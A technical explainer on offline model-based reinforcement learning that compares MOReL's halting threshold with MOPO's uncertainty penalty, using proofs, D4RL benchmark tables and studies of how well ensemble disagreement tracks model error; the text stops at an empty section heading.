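The proof is one chain:

$$J(\hat\pi,\mathcal M) \ge J(\hat\pi,\tilde{\mathcal M}) \ge J(\pi,\tilde{\mathcal M}) = J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge J(\pi,\mathcal M) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

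The first step is the lower bound for $\hat\pi$, and the next holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the penalized model. The equality subtracts the penalties that $\pi$ incurs. The last step is needed because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$, an error that the lemma also limits to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The factor of 2 therefore accounts for both the penalty on $\pi$ and this possible error.

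If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, the theorem implies that MOPO should do about as well as $\pi$ or better, as long as the model is accurate along $\pi$'s trajectories. How far MOPO falls short of the optimal policy depends on the model error along the optimal policy's trajectories. The inequality holds for all comparison policies at once, including the one that best balances return and risk, so the user doesn't need to specify how far MOPO should stray from the data.

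If the error were the same $\alpha$ at every pair, the total penalty would equal MOReL's $E_{\text{model}}$ once we restore the missing factor of 2. MOPO's guarantee is more informative when errors are concentrated. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, a policy that encounters a total variation error of 0.01 on one early step and none elsewhere has a total penalty of about 1 point, compared with 99 if the error occurred at every step. But the theorem adds up errors along the model's rollouts, whereas MOReL's halting term depends on when the policy reaches unknown pairs in the real environment.

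### The penalty in the program is not disagreement

An admissible estimator would need a guarantee about the true dynamics, so the program uses a heuristic. Each network $i$ in the ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward, with mean $\mu_i(s,a)$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i(s,a)$. The penalty uses only the covariances:

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Yu and colleagues describe the result as the maximum standard deviation of the learned models, although a covariance matrix strictly contains variances. Either way, the program takes the largest of the networks' individual uncertainty estimates and never compares their mean predictions.

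MOPO's penalty is therefore a different signal from MOReL's. At the lunge, the networks' means differ, but each may predict a narrow spread. MOReL's detector would then register a large disagreement, while MOPO's penalty would be small. On the well-recorded slippery patch, the networks would agree but the penalty would be large. This penalty would remain even if the model were perfect, although an ideal penalty would then be zero. It would also count the risk of skidding twice, since an accurate model already includes the skids in the imagined return.

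Yu and colleagues wanted their estimator to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that ensembles estimate the average outcome well and that a well-specified network can recover the true aleatoric uncertainty, but acknowledge their estimator has no theoretical guarantee. Taking the maximum across the ensemble may capture some epistemic uncertainty, because the networks' variance predictions can also differ far from the data. The user also chooses the weight $\lambda$ instead of using the theorem's $\gamma c$.

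*UNIQ* (2026) wrongly describes MOPO's penalty as ensemble disagreement, defined as the standard deviation across the transition models. Other texts get it right. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty as the largest norm of any covariance matrix. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it "Max Aleatoric", and *VIPO* (2025) uses nearly the same name. *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark for offline methods, treats MOPO's default penalty and disagreement as separate options. The mistake would make MOPO's results count as evidence for disagreement, when most of them are evidence about predicted variance.

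### Training and benchmark results

MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. It generates short rollouts as MBPO does, picking one of the five networks at random for each step. It then subtracts the penalty from the reward. According to Lu and colleagues, the penalty uses all seven networks. On the standard benchmark, rollouts last at most five steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns a value function and a policy together, trains on batches of 5% recorded and 95% imagined transitions. The theorem, by contrast, assumes full-length episodes and a policy that is optimal in the penalized model.

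Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets, four each for the hopper, half-cheetah and walker. It had the highest average score on six, including all three "mixed" datasets. Compared with MBPO, which has no penalty, it scored higher on 11 of the 12. The hopper's results include the exception:

| Hopper dataset | Behavioral cloning | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
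| medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

On the medium-expert data, MOPO scored less than half as much as the unpenalized method and about a fifth as much as plain imitation. It also did poorly on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that the recorded actions there were too alike for the model to generalize. MOPO's best hopper score came from the more varied mixed data. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24.7 on the mixed hopper data. Yu and colleagues also chose the rollout length and penalty weight for each dataset by final performance, which favours MOPO.

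Another experiment used a simulated HIV treatment task, in which the policy sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO averaged a score of 13,485, against 11,709 for BEAR, a leading model-free method of the time. The best episode in the training data scored 15,986, and ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the simulator reached 25,716.

### Tasks that the recordings did not show

A benchmark is a weak test of whether a policy can safely go beyond the data if the recorded robot was already attempting the task. Yu and colleagues therefore built two tasks in which the goal changes after the recording. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a half-cheetah learning to run, and the new reward adds 15 points per unit of height above the starting position. In ant-angle, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward is for running at an angle of 30 degrees.

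MOPO averaged 4,017 on the jumping task, where the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward and the best model-free method averaged 1,070. Its advantage on ant-angle was much smaller. It averaged 2,531 there, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 2,333 for the best model-free method. For both tasks, Yu and colleagues generated rollouts with random actions instead of the policy's own because this worked better.

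These tasks are also the most useful test of the penalty itself. Yu and colleagues replaced it with true disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any network's mean prediction and the ensemble average. They also tested MOPO with no penalty and with an oracle penalty equal to the model's actual error. The table gives average returns and standard deviations across six runs (three for MBPO).

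| Variant | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Halfcheetah-jump | Ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, predicted variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| MOPO, disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| MOPO, no penalty | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO | 5,598 ± 1,285 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 65 |
| MOPO, actual error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

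Ant-angle gives the clearest evidence that a penalty can be essential. Both versions without a penalty scored close to zero, with little variation between runs, while both penalties produced a policy that ran in roughly the right direction. The average of −981 without a penalty on halfcheetah-jump is much weaker evidence. Its standard deviation is 5,625, so some runs must have failed badly while others did well, and MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on the same task. On the ordinary half-cheetah data, removing the penalty made the results more variable but did not change the average.

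Predicted variance did better than disagreement on both altered tasks, but each gap is about twice its standard error, which suggests an advantage without establishing it. The two were almost equal on the ordinary half-cheetah task and on a walker dataset (1,916 and 1,924). Yu and colleagues regard the oracle as an upper limit for their approach, yet MOPO slightly outscored it on the jumping task, so a good score doesn't show that the penalty measures error accurately. Replacing the largest predicted variance with the average made no clear difference (4,141 and 4,166 over three runs).

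Turning the target direction further from straight ahead shows where the method stops working:

| Target angle | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

Each angle has its own reward function, so scores are comparable only within a row. At 30 degrees, MOPO scored higher than any recorded episode. At 45 degrees it reached 81% of the best episode's score, and at 60 degrees it did no better than the average episode. At 90 degrees it scored below zero. MOPO could extend the recorded behaviour to a nearby goal, but it could not produce a sideways run from data that contained hardly any sideways running.

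### Stopping at an uncertain step or paying for it

Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO may in principle have an advantage over MOReL because its policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the episode. An example with invented numbers shows the possible gain. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. A safe route gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a discounted return of 10. Another route begins with one uncertain crossing that gives no reward, and then gives 2 per step forever. If the crossing works, the discounted return is 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

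Under MOPO's penalty, the second route is worth $18 - \lambda u$, so the policy crosses if $\lambda u$ is below 8. Under MOReL, once the detector classes the crossing as unknown, the crossing leads to HALT. The route is then worth −18 if HALT gives a reward of −2 a step, and 0 if HALT gives a reward of 0. The policy takes the safe route in both cases, however good the far side is.

If crossing fails with probability $p$ and failure yields no reward from then on, the true value of crossing is $18(1-p)$, and crossing is worthwhile when $p$ is below 4/9. A model that is certain of success has a total variation error of $p$. With rewards between 0 and 2, the theorem's weight is $\lambda = 0.9 \times 2/(1-0.9) = 18$, so with a perfect error estimate MOPO values the route at $18 - 18p$ and always makes the right choice. At a failure chance of 10%, crossing is worth 16.2, and MOReL loses 6.2 points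 by avoiding it.

This advantage depends on the size of the error estimate, not just on whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the true chance of failure is 60% but the estimate is 20%. MOPO then values the crossing at 14.4 and takes it, although it is worth only 7.2. MOReL avoids that loss if its detector flags the crossing. If the detector misses it, MOReL applies no penalty and values the route at 18. A soft penalty is preferable when the estimated error is roughly proportional to the harm it could do. A hard stop requires only a reliable division between safe and unsafe predictions, but it gives up every gain that lies beyond an uncertain step.

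Lu and colleagues replayed imagined hopper episodes in the physics simulator and found that the errors came in short spikes, after which the model's predictions could become accurate again. They suggest that this may favour penalizing individual transitions without ending the rollout. But accurate predictions after a spike don't make the imagined return correct. If the model wrongly predicts the outcome of a lunge, it may then simulate realistic hopping when the real robot would have fallen. The penalty on that one step has to offset all the reward that follows it, which is why the theorem's $\lambda$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

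### Why the quoted averages do not settle the comparison

Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO over the 12 D4RL datasets. This gap is not decisive, because they copied MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper, which used the first version of the datasets (v0). According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL's scores come from version 2, whose hopper recordings have higher returns.

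*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists version 2 scores for MOPO, which average 70.3. The table below shows each robot's average across its four datasets.

| Robot | MOReL, v2 | MOPO, v0 | MOPO, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 69.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 40.3 | 48.5 | 68.6 |
| Walker | 65.1 | 28.8 | 72.5 |
| All 12 datasets | 64.4 | 36.7 | 70.3 |

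(The version 0 average is 36.7 here because Kidambi and colleagues copied one score as 34.4 instead of 35.4.) On version 2, MOPO leads on eight datasets and MOReL on four, three of them for the hopper. Behavioral cloning, which has no model or penalty, also shows how much the data changed. It scores 6.6 on the walker's medium dataset in Yu and colleagues' results and 70.9 in Sims and colleagues'.

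The reversal doesn't prove that a soft penalty is better, because tuning has effects of the same size. Lu and colleagues reran MOPO on version 0 and averaged 34.2. When they tuned the type and weight of the penalty, the rollout length and the number of networks separately for each dataset, the average rose to 65.2. This 31-point gain is larger than the original gap between the two methods. Different tuning may also explain part of MOPO's higher scores on version 2.

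MOReL and MOPO differ in much more than how they treat uncertain steps. MOReL trains on long episodes with natural policy gradient, while MOPO trains on short branches with soft actor-critic. Lu and colleagues also found details in MOReL's code that are missing from its paper, including a minimum episode length of four steps and a reward function that appeared to be hand-written rather than learned. They conclude that it is unclear whether MOReL scored better because of its pessimistic MDP or despite it. *DT²* (2026) compares the methods on the same data but does not isolate the effect of the halting rule, because it still gives MOReL four networks and MOPO seven.

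## How well disagreement tracks the model's real errors

MOReL's threshold only requires a measure that is larger where the model is more wrong, but MOPO's penalty also depends on the size of the measure. Researchers can test both properties on D4RL by loading an imagined state and action into the physics simulator and comparing the model's prediction with the correct next state. In these tests, ensemble-based measures usually rank errors fairly well, but they estimate the size of errors inaccurately and don't detect errors that all the networks share.

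### Measures of uncertainty

Lu and colleagues compared the measures that offline and online methods had used up to 2021. The formulas below are for one component of the next state. Each of $N$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for that component, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means.

| Measure | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | $\max_i \sigma_i$ | MOPO, which uses the variance |
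| Maximum pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j} \lvert\mu_i-\mu_j\rvert$ | MOReL |
| Ensemble variance | $\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$ | general work on ensembles |
| Log-likelihood variance | $\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log\hat P_i(s' \mid s,a)\big]$ | an offline method for camera images |
| Leave-one-out KL | $D_{KL}\big(\hat P_i \,\Vert\, \hat P_{-i}\big)$ | an online method |

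The ensemble variance is the average predicted noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means, and its square root is the ensemble standard deviation. Some texts, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use only the variance of the means. The log-likelihood variance draws a next state $s'$ from one network and takes the variance of the log-probabilities that the networks assign to it. Leave-one-out KL picks a network at random and compares its predicted Gaussian with a single Gaussian that summarizes the others, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

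The next table applies the three simplest measures to four invented networks that predict the hopper's torso tilt in radians.

| Situation | Predicted means | Each $\sigma_i$ | Largest $\sigma_i$ | Pairwise difference | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hop | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Lunge | 0.08, 0.15, 0.24, 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.090 |
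| Slippery patch | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |

For the lunge, the average predicted variance (0.0004) and the variance of the means (0.0076) add up to 0.0080, which gives an ensemble standard deviation of 0.090. The largest predicted standard deviation and the pairwise difference rank the lunge and the slippery patch in opposite orders. The ensemble standard deviation is about the same for both, although more data would reduce the uncertainty only for the lunge.

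The other two measures are unstable even in this small example. If $s'$ is the first network's mean, the log-likelihood variance of the lunge is 679. Halving every $\sigma_i$ without moving the means raises it to about 10,900. Leave-one-out KL scores the lunge 3.3 if it happens to pick the first network and 1.3 if it picks the third.

### Tests against the simulator

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on the half-cheetah and the hopper. In the transfer test, they trained networks on one D4RL dataset and measured the networks' errors on other datasets for the same robot. In the replay test, which is closer to offline training, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed each imagined step in the simulator.

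The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets. A rank correlation is 1 if the measure puts all transitions in the same order as their true errors, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
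| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best throughout, but only by a few hundredths. On the half-cheetah, the scores of all three useful measures fell by about 0.2 when the data came from policies that exploited the model. Lu and colleagues concluded that the field needs measures better suited to the errors that arise in training. Scores did not fall this way on the hopper, so exploitation does not always make errors harder to rank.

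Disagreement tracks the error less well if the penalty has to be proportional to the squared error. In the replay test, the linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the squared error was 0.52 on the half-cheetah and 0.55 on the hopper, so a linear penalty would account for less than a third of the variation in squared error. Lu and colleagues put more weight on rank correlation, since nobody knows whether the harm an error does to the return is proportional to the squared error.

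The paper also tested the measures as alarms, which is how MOReL uses disagreement, by treating the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as events to detect. For the largest 10%, the ensemble standard deviation had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90, meaning that it was higher for a randomly chosen large error than for a randomly chosen smaller one 90% of the time. For the largest 1%, the AUC was 0.93.

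Because large errors are rare, many alarms are false, which these figures don't show. Average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over possible thresholds, was 0.55 for the largest 10% of errors and 0.25 for the largest 1%. Both are far above the 0.10 and 0.01 that an uninformative alarm would score. Still, averaged over thresholds, roughly three out of four alarms for the largest 1% of errors are false, though some of these will be for errors that are only slightly smaller. MOReL's pairwise difference had almost identical scores, so its choice of measure makes little difference here.

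The number of networks also affects the disagreement measures. For the same input, adding a fifth network to an ensemble of four can only raise the maximum pairwise difference or leave it unchanged. The ensemble standard deviation can rise or fall, and Lu and colleagues found that it changed much less as they added networks. They found no best number of networks, because adding more improved or worsened the correlation with error depending on the robot, the data and the measure. A user who changes the number of networks may therefore have to reset the threshold or penalty weight.

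*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed the main pattern with a similar replay test on 15 D4RL datasets, using 10,000 imagined transitions from each. The average rank correlation was 0.71 for the maximum pairwise difference, 0.70 for the largest predicted variance and 0.14 for leave-one-out KL. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) still describes the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as the measure that existing model-based algorithms use.

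### Good ranking with the wrong scale

A correlation cannot show whether a spread of 0.1 goes with errors of about 0.1 or about 3. Singh (2026) tested this in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, using a model of a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) released the model and describe it in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. Their method subtracts a penalty equal to the standard deviation of five networks' mean predictions.

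Over 100-step rollouts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. Both tend to grow during a rollout, so a step counter would also rank errors to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better.

The spread was much too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would be smaller than it. At the first step only 16% were smaller, and over 100 steps only 4.6% were. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps.

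The one-step figure is more relevant to a penalty like MOPO's, because MOPO's theorem penalizes the error of each single prediction and accounts for accumulation by summing over the rollout. Tuning the penalty weight can correct for a constant factor of 6.6, but someone who sets the weight from the theorem, treating the spread as the error, would penalize far too little. Singh did not train any policies, so the effect of the wrong scale on a trained policy is unknown. The results also come from one robot with one gait.

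Part of the shortfall arises because the five networks share most of their layers and 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only through the rest. Singh also trained ensembles from scratch on the same data, with either shared layers or fully separate networks. At the first step, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied with shared layers and 2.6 times with separate networks. These figures come from only four test trajectories, but a comparison over 100 steps on 20 trajectories also favoured separate networks. MOReL and MOPO both use separate networks, so disagreement probably tracks error better in those methods than in the released robot model.

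The robot model's predicted noise was even less useful, for a reason that Singh traced to the training loss. The program draws a sample from the predicted bell curve and minimizes its squared distance from the recorded outcome $y$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. Whatever the data, this is lowest at $\sigma=0$, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero. On artificial data with known noise, the resulting estimates were 22 times too small, while a standard likelihood loss gave estimates that were right on average. The robot's penalty ignores predicted noise, so this flaw did not affect it. A penalty based on the largest predicted variance would have almost vanished.

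### Errors that all the networks share

Suppose the four networks predict tilts of 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.16 radians for a different lunge, and the true tilt is 0.25. The hopper falls, but all four networks predict that it stays upright. The maximum pairwise difference is 0.02, close to the 0.01 for an ordinary hop, so a threshold of 0.05 would class the lunge as known. MOReL would then credit the policy with all the reward the model predicts after the lunge.

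The networks can agree on a wrong prediction because they have so much in common. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all members learn from the same fixed dataset, so there may be regions where none of them generalizes well. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns of a similar problem in networks that replace engineering simulations, where members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

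More data does not always help, because the network architecture may be unable to represent the true dynamics. Fang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 10,000 transitions from an artificial environment in which the next state jumps when the state or action crosses certain values. Near a jump, the networks predicted an average of the outcomes on either side, which never occurred in the data. A legged robot's dynamics jump in this way whenever a foot touches the ground. If every network in an ensemble smooths a jump in the same way, they will agree on an impossible outcome. Singh calls this error model inadequacy and notes that disagreement among ensemble members cannot measure it.

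Errors that the disagreement signal misses matter more when a policy is trained against it. Suppose the model overrates 1,000 possible actions and the signal flags 950 of them. The other 50 still look like improvements, so training steers the policy towards them. The signal misses only 5% of the overrated actions, but it may miss nearly all of those that the trained policy uses.

The replay tests don't measure this effect, because Lu et al. and Qiao et al. trained their policies without a penalty, so nothing pushed the policies towards errors with low disagreement. The correlations may therefore be too optimistic for a policy trained under a penalty or a halting rule. MOReL's training curves are more reassuring. They showed no substantial overestimates, which suggests that missed errors did little damage with the robots and thresholds tested.

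### False alarms and harmless randomness

Networks can also disagree where the model is accurate enough. Suppose they predict forward speeds of 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 metres per second and the true speed is 2.5. Their average is correct, and no prediction is off by more than 0.3. But the maximum pairwise difference is 0.6, more than twice the 0.23 for the dangerous lunge. The distance adds speeds and angles as if they had the same units, so unless the program rescales them, a threshold of 0.4 would halt the harmless case but not the lunge. Even with suitable scaling, the networks may disagree about something that has no effect on the return.

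A penalty that includes predicted noise counts the risk of skidding on the slippery patch twice, which can change the policy's route. Suppose crossing the patch is worth 2 points more than going around it, even allowing for skids. With a weight of $\lambda=30$ and a predicted standard deviation of 0.10, the penalty is 3 points, so the policy goes around. Maximum pairwise difference is zero here, so a policy trained with it would cross.

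This drawback cannot appear on the D4RL robots because their simulators are deterministic. Predicted noise may even have an unintended use there, because training fits it to the scatter of the recorded outcomes around the network's mean prediction, and in a deterministic simulator that scatter can come only from the network's own errors. This probably explains why MOPO's measure ranks errors nearly as well as disagreement does. The result may not hold in an environment with real randomness, and Lu and colleagues note that work on these methods had so far covered only deterministic environments.

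### Being far from the data and being wrong

Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation was better at detecting large prediction errors than large distances from the recorded data. They measured distance from each imagined state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. The standard deviation detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUC of 0.90 and the largest 10% of distances with an AUC of 0.79.

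In one imagined hopper rollout, distance from the recorded data did not always match prediction error. The model made a badly wrong prediction in a state very similar to the recorded ones, and accurate predictions in other states far from the data. Lu and colleagues also observed that stretches far from the data tended to follow a spike in prediction error, which suggests that a wrong prediction often carries a rollout into unfamiliar states.

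Disagreement also tracked the model's errors better than distance from the data did on the other robots. Across six datasets, Qiao and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.63 between the model's error and the distance from a state-action pair to its nearest recorded neighbour, compared with 0.70 for the maximum pairwise difference. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a larger gap in models of a simulated cheetah. In one family of models, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.78 with error, while distance from the data had 0.52. In another family, the figures were 0.42 and 0.14.

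This can be an advantage over methods that keep a policy close to the recorded actions. A network that has learned how speed changes height may be accurate at heights the hopper never reached. Disagreement would be low there, so the policy could use those states, whereas a penalty on distance would discourage it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the success of model-based methods may depend on such unfamiliar but accurate transitions. MOReL can learn good hopping from random data, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

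Low disagreement far from the training data can be misleading. Neural networks sometimes map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, an effect called feature collapse, and so treat an unfamiliar state as a familiar one. Vakalis tested five networks that predict features of camera images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the starting states and actions came from a policy performing the task, but only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when they came from random behaviour, which was further from the training data. Vakalis also cites work by Berger and colleagues (2026) in which disagreement sometimes fell during a rollout while the physical error grew.

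These results are less favourable than those of the transfer tests on D4RL, where disagreement still ranked errors well on recordings from other policies. The distance at which disagreement stops being informative evidently depends on the model and task. A user with only a fixed dataset has no direct way to find it.

### Replacements for disagreement

SUMO, the method of Qiao and colleagues, uses a search through the recordings instead of a comparison between networks. It joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one vector $x$ and finds the most similar recorded transition $x_{\text{near}}$:

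$$u = \log\big(1+\lVert x - x_{\text{near}}\rVert_2\big)$$

Because the distance includes the predicted next state, it is large even when the dataset contains a similar state and action, if the recorded outcome was very different. On six datasets, its rank correlation with model error averaged 0.83, against 0.63 for the distance without the next state. Over all 15 datasets it also averaged 0.83, against 0.71 for the maximum pairwise difference, and it ranked errors best on 11 of them. Qiao and colleagues did not include the ensemble standard deviation, which was the best measure in the earlier tests, but there it beat the pairwise difference by only 0.02 to 0.04.

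Better ranking also coincided with better policies. Replacing the original measure with SUMO raised MOPO's average score from 59.7 to 69.3 and MOReL's from 70.7 to 75.1. However, the MOPO baseline was weak. On the 12 datasets that most papers use, MOPO averaged 52.3 without SUMO and 61.4 with it, while Fang and colleagues list 70.3 for ordinary MOPO. The gain may be smaller with a well-tuned baseline. SUMO's search also requires a lot of computation when datasets and states are large.

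Fang and colleagues replace the usual prediction network with an energy-based model, which assigns a number, called the energy, to each combination of state, action and possible next state. Training lowers the energy of recorded outcomes and raises that of slightly altered ones. To make a prediction, the program searches for an outcome with low energy. Where the dynamics jump, it can therefore predict an outcome on one side instead of averaging the two. If even the lowest-energy outcome it finds has high energy, the program stops the rollout.

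*Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate the gradient of the data's log-density, $\nabla \log p(s,a)$, and uses its squared length as the penalty, which is therefore larger where the density changes more sharply. In a test environment with data spread evenly inside a square, this penalty closely followed the edges, while an ensemble-based penalty blurred them. The goal lay just inside one edge, and only the policy trained with the gradient penalty learned to reach it.

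The table shows average scores on the 12 D4RL datasets, as listed by Fang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. MOBILE is a 2023 method that penalizes disagreement about values instead of next states.

| Method | Main signal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | largest predicted variance | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | disagreement about values | 80.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | energy, plus disagreement about values | 80.8 |
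| Liu and colleagues | gradient of the data density | 82.0 |

Both newer methods score well above MOPO but only slightly above MOBILE. The scores also don't isolate the quality of the signal, because Fang and colleagues changed the prediction model and added a value penalty. An earlier energy-based method averaged only 35.3 when they reran it, so better predictions alone do not ensure a good policy. Liu and colleagues' method has the highest average in the table, although its signal does not estimate model error and discourages the policy from leaving the data even where the model is accurate. On these benchmarks, policies can apparently perform well even when the signal doesn't closely track the model's errors.

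A score that combines disagreement with another signal may not transfer to new families of models. Vakalis gave equal weight to disagreement and distance from the data, which improved the rank correlation with error by 0.024 in the family used to design the score. In two other families, the same score ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone, by 0.020 and 0.028. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default and advises retesting any added distance term on each new family.

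## Setting the threshold and the penalty, and how policies respond

MOReL needs a disagreement threshold, and MOPO needs a penalty weight and a rollout length. The papers' theorems give no usable values for these settings, and good values differ between robots and datasets. On one hopper dataset, new settings raised MOPO's score from 25 to 106. MOReL and MOPO both found their settings by testing policies in the real environment, which a user with only a dataset cannot do.

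### MOReL's threshold rule

Kidambi and colleagues derive the threshold from the recorded data. They compute the disagreement for every recorded state-action pair and take the mean $\mu_d$, the standard deviation $\sigma_d$ and the maximum $m_d$ of these values. The threshold is

$$\text{threshold} = \mu_d + \beta\,\sigma_d$$

They try values of $\beta$ from 0 to $(m_d-\mu_d)/\sigma_d$ in steps of 5. At the top of this range the threshold equals $m_d$, so the detector flags none of the recorded pairs.

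Suppose disagreement on a hopper dataset has a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.12. Setting $\beta$ to 0, 5 or 10 gives a threshold of 0.02, 0.07 or 0.12. The lunge, with a disagreement of 0.23, is unknown at all three settings, and the ordinary hop, at 0.01, is known at all three. The choice of $\beta$ affects moves in between, such as a recorded stumble with a disagreement of 0.05, which is unknown at $\beta=0$ and known at $\beta=5$.

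A strict threshold can cut long rollouts short even when the policy is good. If the detector flags one step in 100 of a good gait at random, a 400-step rollout has a 1.8% chance of reaching its end. At one step in 1,000, the chance is 67%. With a $\beta$ of 5, almost no recorded pairs would exceed the threshold if disagreement were normally distributed, but it can have a long upper tail. For an arbitrary distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most one recorded pair in 26 exceeds the threshold.

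Kidambi and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each dataset and kept the other settings fixed for each robot. According to Lu and colleagues, the published code calculates and tunes the threshold differently from the method described in the paper, so a value of $\beta$ from one may not suit the other.

### Too much and too little pessimism

In a separate hopper experiment, Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold to various multiples of $m_d$. A flagged step ended the episode with no extra penalty. Training ran for 1,000 updates, and the table gives average returns over the last 100.

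| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × dataset maximum | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × dataset maximum | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × dataset maximum | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 × dataset maximum | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 × dataset maximum | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| no halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The best real return came from setting the threshold to the dataset maximum, which is the highest threshold the $\beta$ rule can produce.

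With a strict threshold, the policy has trouble learning even inside the simulator. A small change in the gait can move the first flagged step from step 300 to step 30, so the return changes abruptly and the algorithm gets a noisy estimate of which changes help. Kidambi and colleagues attribute slow or unstable training to these abrupt endings. A strict threshold also rules out some good gaits, and the table doesn't show how much each effect contributes. The resulting policy did better in reality than in the simulator, by about 770 points at the strictest setting, because a real hopper keeps going after the simulator would halt.

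A loose threshold makes training easier, but the policy collects reward in the model that it wouldn't get in the real environment. Its return in the model exceeded its real return by 218 points when the threshold was five times the dataset maximum, and by 846 points without halting.

Some of the differences between rows may be noise. Hopping earns positive rewards, so with the same networks, loosening the threshold can hardly lower any competent policy's imagined return. Yet training reached an imagined return of only 3,246 with the threshold at five times the maximum, against 3,543 at the maximum. The optimizer must have found a policy that scores worse in the model, which may explain part of the fall in real return. Comparing imagined and real returns within each row gives better evidence of exploitation, because both figures describe the same policies.

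Kidambi and colleagues recommend less pessimism if training in the simulator struggles, and more if the simulated return substantially exceeds the real one. A user can check the first condition offline but not the second. The simulated return is also not enough on its own for choosing the threshold, because it was highest with no halting, and that setting had the second-worst real return in the table.

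### The penalty weight and its units

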